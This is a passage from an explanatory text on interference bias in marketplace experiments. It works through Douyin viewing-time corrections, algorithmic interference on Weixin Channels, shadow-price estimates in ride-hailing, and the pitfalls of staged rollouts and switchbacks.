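In the tomato market, the agency could raise the price by 10 cents a crate for a random half of farmers and shoppers and lower it by 10 cents for the rest. Farmers receiving the higher price would earn 20 × $0.20 = $4 a week more than the other farmers. Shoppers facing the higher price would buy 0.6 fewer crates for each farmer in the market. A one-crate change in excess demand therefore corresponds to a change of about $4 / 0.6 = $6.67 in a farmer's profit. The new seed reduces excess demand by six crates per farmer, so the spillover effect is about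 −$40.

Adding this to the direct effect gives the effect of a slightly wider release, which can differ from the effect of full release. The estimate is biased if some spillovers do not pass through the price.

The method loses precision because it keeps the price changes too small to disturb the market. In its theory, the changes must shrink as the market grows, which makes their effects harder to detect. With a hundred times as many participants, the typical error in the estimate of the direct effect falls by a factor of ten, but the error in the estimate of the spillover effect falls by a factor of about three at best.

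### Counting later viewing at Douyin

Some methods keep the ordinary trial and correct the estimate afterward. In *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), Farias, Li and colleagues developed such a method for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Douyin wanted to know whether high-definition livestreams would increase total viewing time. It could assign the feature only to creators, who compete for viewers' limited time.

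Suppose a viewer has 30 minutes and sees two videos, each equally likely to be high-definition (H) or standard (S). She would watch an H video for 20 minutes and an S video for 15, but she stops when her time runs out. For each video, the ordinary estimate counts only the minutes she spends watching it, while the correction counts all the minutes from its start to the end of the session.

| Videos | Minutes watched | H minus S, own minutes | H minus S, minutes to the end |
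|---|---|---|---|
| H, H | 20, 10 | 30 | 40 |
| H, S | 20, 10 | 10 | 20 |
| S, H | 15, 15 | 0 | −15 |
| S, S | 15, 15 | −30 | −45 |
| Average | | 2.5 | 0 |

Each type makes up half of the videos, so the estimators double these averages. The ordinary estimate is a gain of 5 minutes. The corrected estimate is zero, which is right because the viewer always watches for 30 minutes.

In reinforcement learning, an action's long-run value is the expected total reward from that action onward. The method estimates the difference in long-run value between the two types of video when half of all videos are treated. It doesn't require data on the viewer's mood or remaining time, which the platform can't fully observe.

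The correction removes the main part of the bias but not all of it. Let δ be the most that the treatment can change the probabilities of a viewer's next state. The bias of the ordinary estimate and the true effect are both proportional to δ, so a milder treatment does not make the bias smaller relative to the effect. The bias of the corrected estimate is at most proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts the limit on that bias to a quarter.

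Farias and colleagues built the method into Douyin's experimentation system, but their detailed results come from a simulation calibrated to Douyin users' behavior. The table shows average estimates with 100 million simulated viewers, about a day's traffic, as percentages of total viewing time without the feature.

| True effect | Ordinary estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01% | +0.30% | −0.05% |
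| −0.17% | +0.99% | −0.15% |
| −0.50% | +2.95% | −0.49% |
| −1.89% | +9.43% | −1.92% |

The ordinary estimate had the wrong sign every time. Importance sampling over whole sessions was unbiased, but its estimates had standard deviations of 17 to 35 percentage points. The simplest version of the correction was also too noisy, with standard deviations of 2 to 3 points. The version in the table reduced them to 0.03 or 0.04 points by using a simple forecast of each viewer's remaining time.

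The correction relies on the treatment not changing any video's chance of being shown. It also adds up viewing only within a session, so it would miss gradual changes in how often viewers opened the app.

### When the treatment changes what viewers see

An experiment on a new ranking algorithm needs another correction because the algorithm changes which videos a platform shows. In *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference*, Zhan, Han and colleagues (2024) tested one correction on an algorithm that chooses which paid promotional videos to show on Weixin Channels, a Chinese short-video service.

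In a trial that randomized creators, treated videos made up half of the videos but got 56 percent of the views. If each choice is between two equally suitable videos, one treated and one not, and the new algorithm multiplies the treated video's weight by 1.27, that video appears 1.27/2.27 = 56 percent of the time. At full release both videos would be treated and each would appear half the time, so this advantage would vanish. The treated and untreated videos also reached different viewers, whose averages differed by 7 to 9 percent on four measures that predict engagement.

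Zhan and colleagues fitted one model of how the algorithm chooses among up to 15 videos and another of how viewers respond to the chosen video. They used both models to calculate outcomes with every creator treated and with none treated, then used the random assignments to correct for errors in the models.

To check the results, the researchers divided viewers and creators into three separate markets for eight days in 2024. One ran the ordinary trial, one used only the new algorithm and one used only the old. On one of three engagement measures, the comparison between the separate markets showed a significant fall, while the ordinary estimates showed a significant rise. The corrected estimate showed a fall of similar size to the one in the market comparison, and was consistent with that comparison on the other two measures.

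This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but each separate market had only a third of the videos and viewers, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could differ on the full platform. Their method also leaves out long-term changes in what creators produce.

### Shadow prices on matching platforms

Ride-hailing has an advantage over most markets because the company's own program decides which driver serves which customer. *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices* (Bright, Delarue and Lobel, 2022) uses this program to correct for interference bias in a trial. For each type of request, the program calculates a shadow price, the amount one more such request would add to the total value of all matches.

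This version of one of their examples has 600 drivers. A ride with one of the 100 best-placed drivers is worth $32 to the company. Rides with the next five groups of 100 are worth $16, $8, $4, $2 and $1. A discount for all customers would raise requests from 150 to 550 and the total value from $4,000 to $6,250, a gain of $2,250.

The company offers the discount to a random half of its customers and receives 350 requests, 275 of them from people with the discount. The program ignores who has the discount, so rides in both groups are worth the same on average.

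| Method | Calculation | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparison | 400 extra requests × average value of $16.57 | $6,629 |
| Shadow price | 400 extra requests × $4 | $1,600 |
| Rerunning the program | Value of 550 requests − value of 150 | $2,250 |

The ordinary comparison values each extra ride the same as the average ride, although the best-placed drivers are already busy. The shadow price uses the value of one more ride at the tested level of demand. Rerunning the program with the estimated request numbers gives the exact answer in this example and in very large markets, but it can be badly biased in small ones, where chance variation matters more. The shadow price correctly measures the effect of a slightly wider release in small markets too.

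Bright and colleagues prove that, in a large market, the shadow-price estimate is no more biased than the ordinary comparison if half the customers receive the treatment and it moves demand for every type of ride in the same direction. With other shares, it can be more biased. Suppose there are 625 drivers, and a promotion would raise requests from zero to 1,000 if everyone received it. If 75 percent of customers receive it, their 750 requests keep all the drivers busy, so one more request adds no rides. The shadow-price estimate is then zero rides and the ordinary comparison gives 833, while the true effect is 625.

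In simulations based on New York taxi trips from June 2023, both corrections removed nearly all the bias when drivers were scarce. The locations were real, but the researchers simulated the increase in demand. The analysis holds the supply of drivers fixed, so it does not account for drivers who change their hours once a discount becomes permanent.

### From 1 percent to everyone

Many organizations release a policy in stages, starting with perhaps 1 percent of users. This limits the damage from a bad policy, but a 1 percent trial shows only the effects of a release at that scale. The ride discount shows how extrapolating linearly from the early stages can go wrong.

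| Customers with the discount | Requests | Gain in total value | Straight-line forecast for full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 154 | $64 | $6,400 |
| 5% | 170 | $320 | $6,400 |
| 10% | 190 | $640 | $6,400 |
| 25% | 250 | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| 50% | 350 | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| 100% | 550 | $2,250 | $2,250 |

The first three stages all predict a gain of $6,400, so they seem to confirm one another. The gain stops rising in proportion to the share only after the share reaches 12.5 percent, when the company has used all the drivers whose rides are worth $16. Small trials can also underestimate the gain, for example if a messaging service becomes useful only when most of a person's friends have it.

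Estimates based on shadow prices have the same limitation. Bright and colleagues show that in a large market their estimate would be right on average if the company picked the treated share at random from 0 to 100 percent. But a single trial of the discount could produce an estimate anywhere from $400 to $6,400, depending on the share.

A company can learn more by choosing where to start. Treating everyone in one of 100 similar towns may involve as few people as treating 1 percent of customers everywhere, but it shows what happens when local drivers run short. The estimate is less precise, though, because the company has only one treated town.

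### Responses that arrive late

People may still be adapting when a stage ends. If they complete a tenth of their remaining adjustment each week, a company that doubles the treated share every two weeks will see only 19 percent of the response to each stage before starting the next.

Switchbacks are especially unsuitable for measuring effects that develop slowly. Bright and colleagues give the example of a new app design that users find confusing at first but later prefer. If each user keeps one design throughout a trial, analysts can exclude the first weeks, but a switchback would keep changing the design before users got used to it.

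A rival may also wait, either because a small trial costs it too little to justify a response or because it needs months to change its own product. Or it could respond early, cutting prices in the trial towns to make the new policy look like a failure. In either case, the trial may not show how the rival would respond to a full release. Releasing the policy fully in one town gives local competitors a reason to react, but a national competitor still has little to lose there.

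Some effects last after the policy ends, and a switchback can hide them. Suppose a higher fee earns a company an extra $50 on each day it applies, but also drives away customers who would have brought in $2 on each later day. In a switchback that sets the fee by a coin flip each day, high-fee and low-fee days follow the same number of earlier high-fee days on average, so their average losses from departed customers are the same. The comparison shows a gain of $50 a day. If the company then charged the higher fee for 100 days, it would earn an extra $5,000 from the fee but lose $9,900 from departed customers over those days.

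Returning to the old fee would not bring back the lost customers. When a company suspects that a policy does lasting harm, it can keep a few towns on that policy for a long time and compare them with towns that never had it. It should also limit the first stage of the release so that it could accept the damage even if it were permanent.

### What to record at each stage

| Record | What it can reveal |
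|---|---|
| Share treated in each area and week | Whether the effect per person changes with reach |
| Prices, waiting times and spare capacity | Whether a shortage is about to change the trend |
| Outcomes of untreated people | Spillovers onto people outside the program |
| Effects by time since release, rivals' prices, and users who join or leave | Whether people are still adapting |

In the ride example, these records would have shown signs of a problem while the gains were still growing linearly. At the 10 percent stage, only 10 drivers whose rides were worth $16 were still free. The average value of an untreated customer's ride had already fallen by about 8 percent, from $26.67 to $24.42, because customers with the discount were taking some of the best-placed drivers.

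A company also needs to separate the effect of each stage from changes that would have happened anyway. If orders are growing by 1 percent a week and a release takes ten weeks, a before-and-after comparison would show about 10 percent growth even if the policy did nothing. The company can avoid this error by choosing at random which areas move to the next stage first, as the French researchers did when they varied the share of job seekers offered help. The comparison between areas ends when they all have the new policy, so a company that expects slow responses should leave some areas on the old one for longer.
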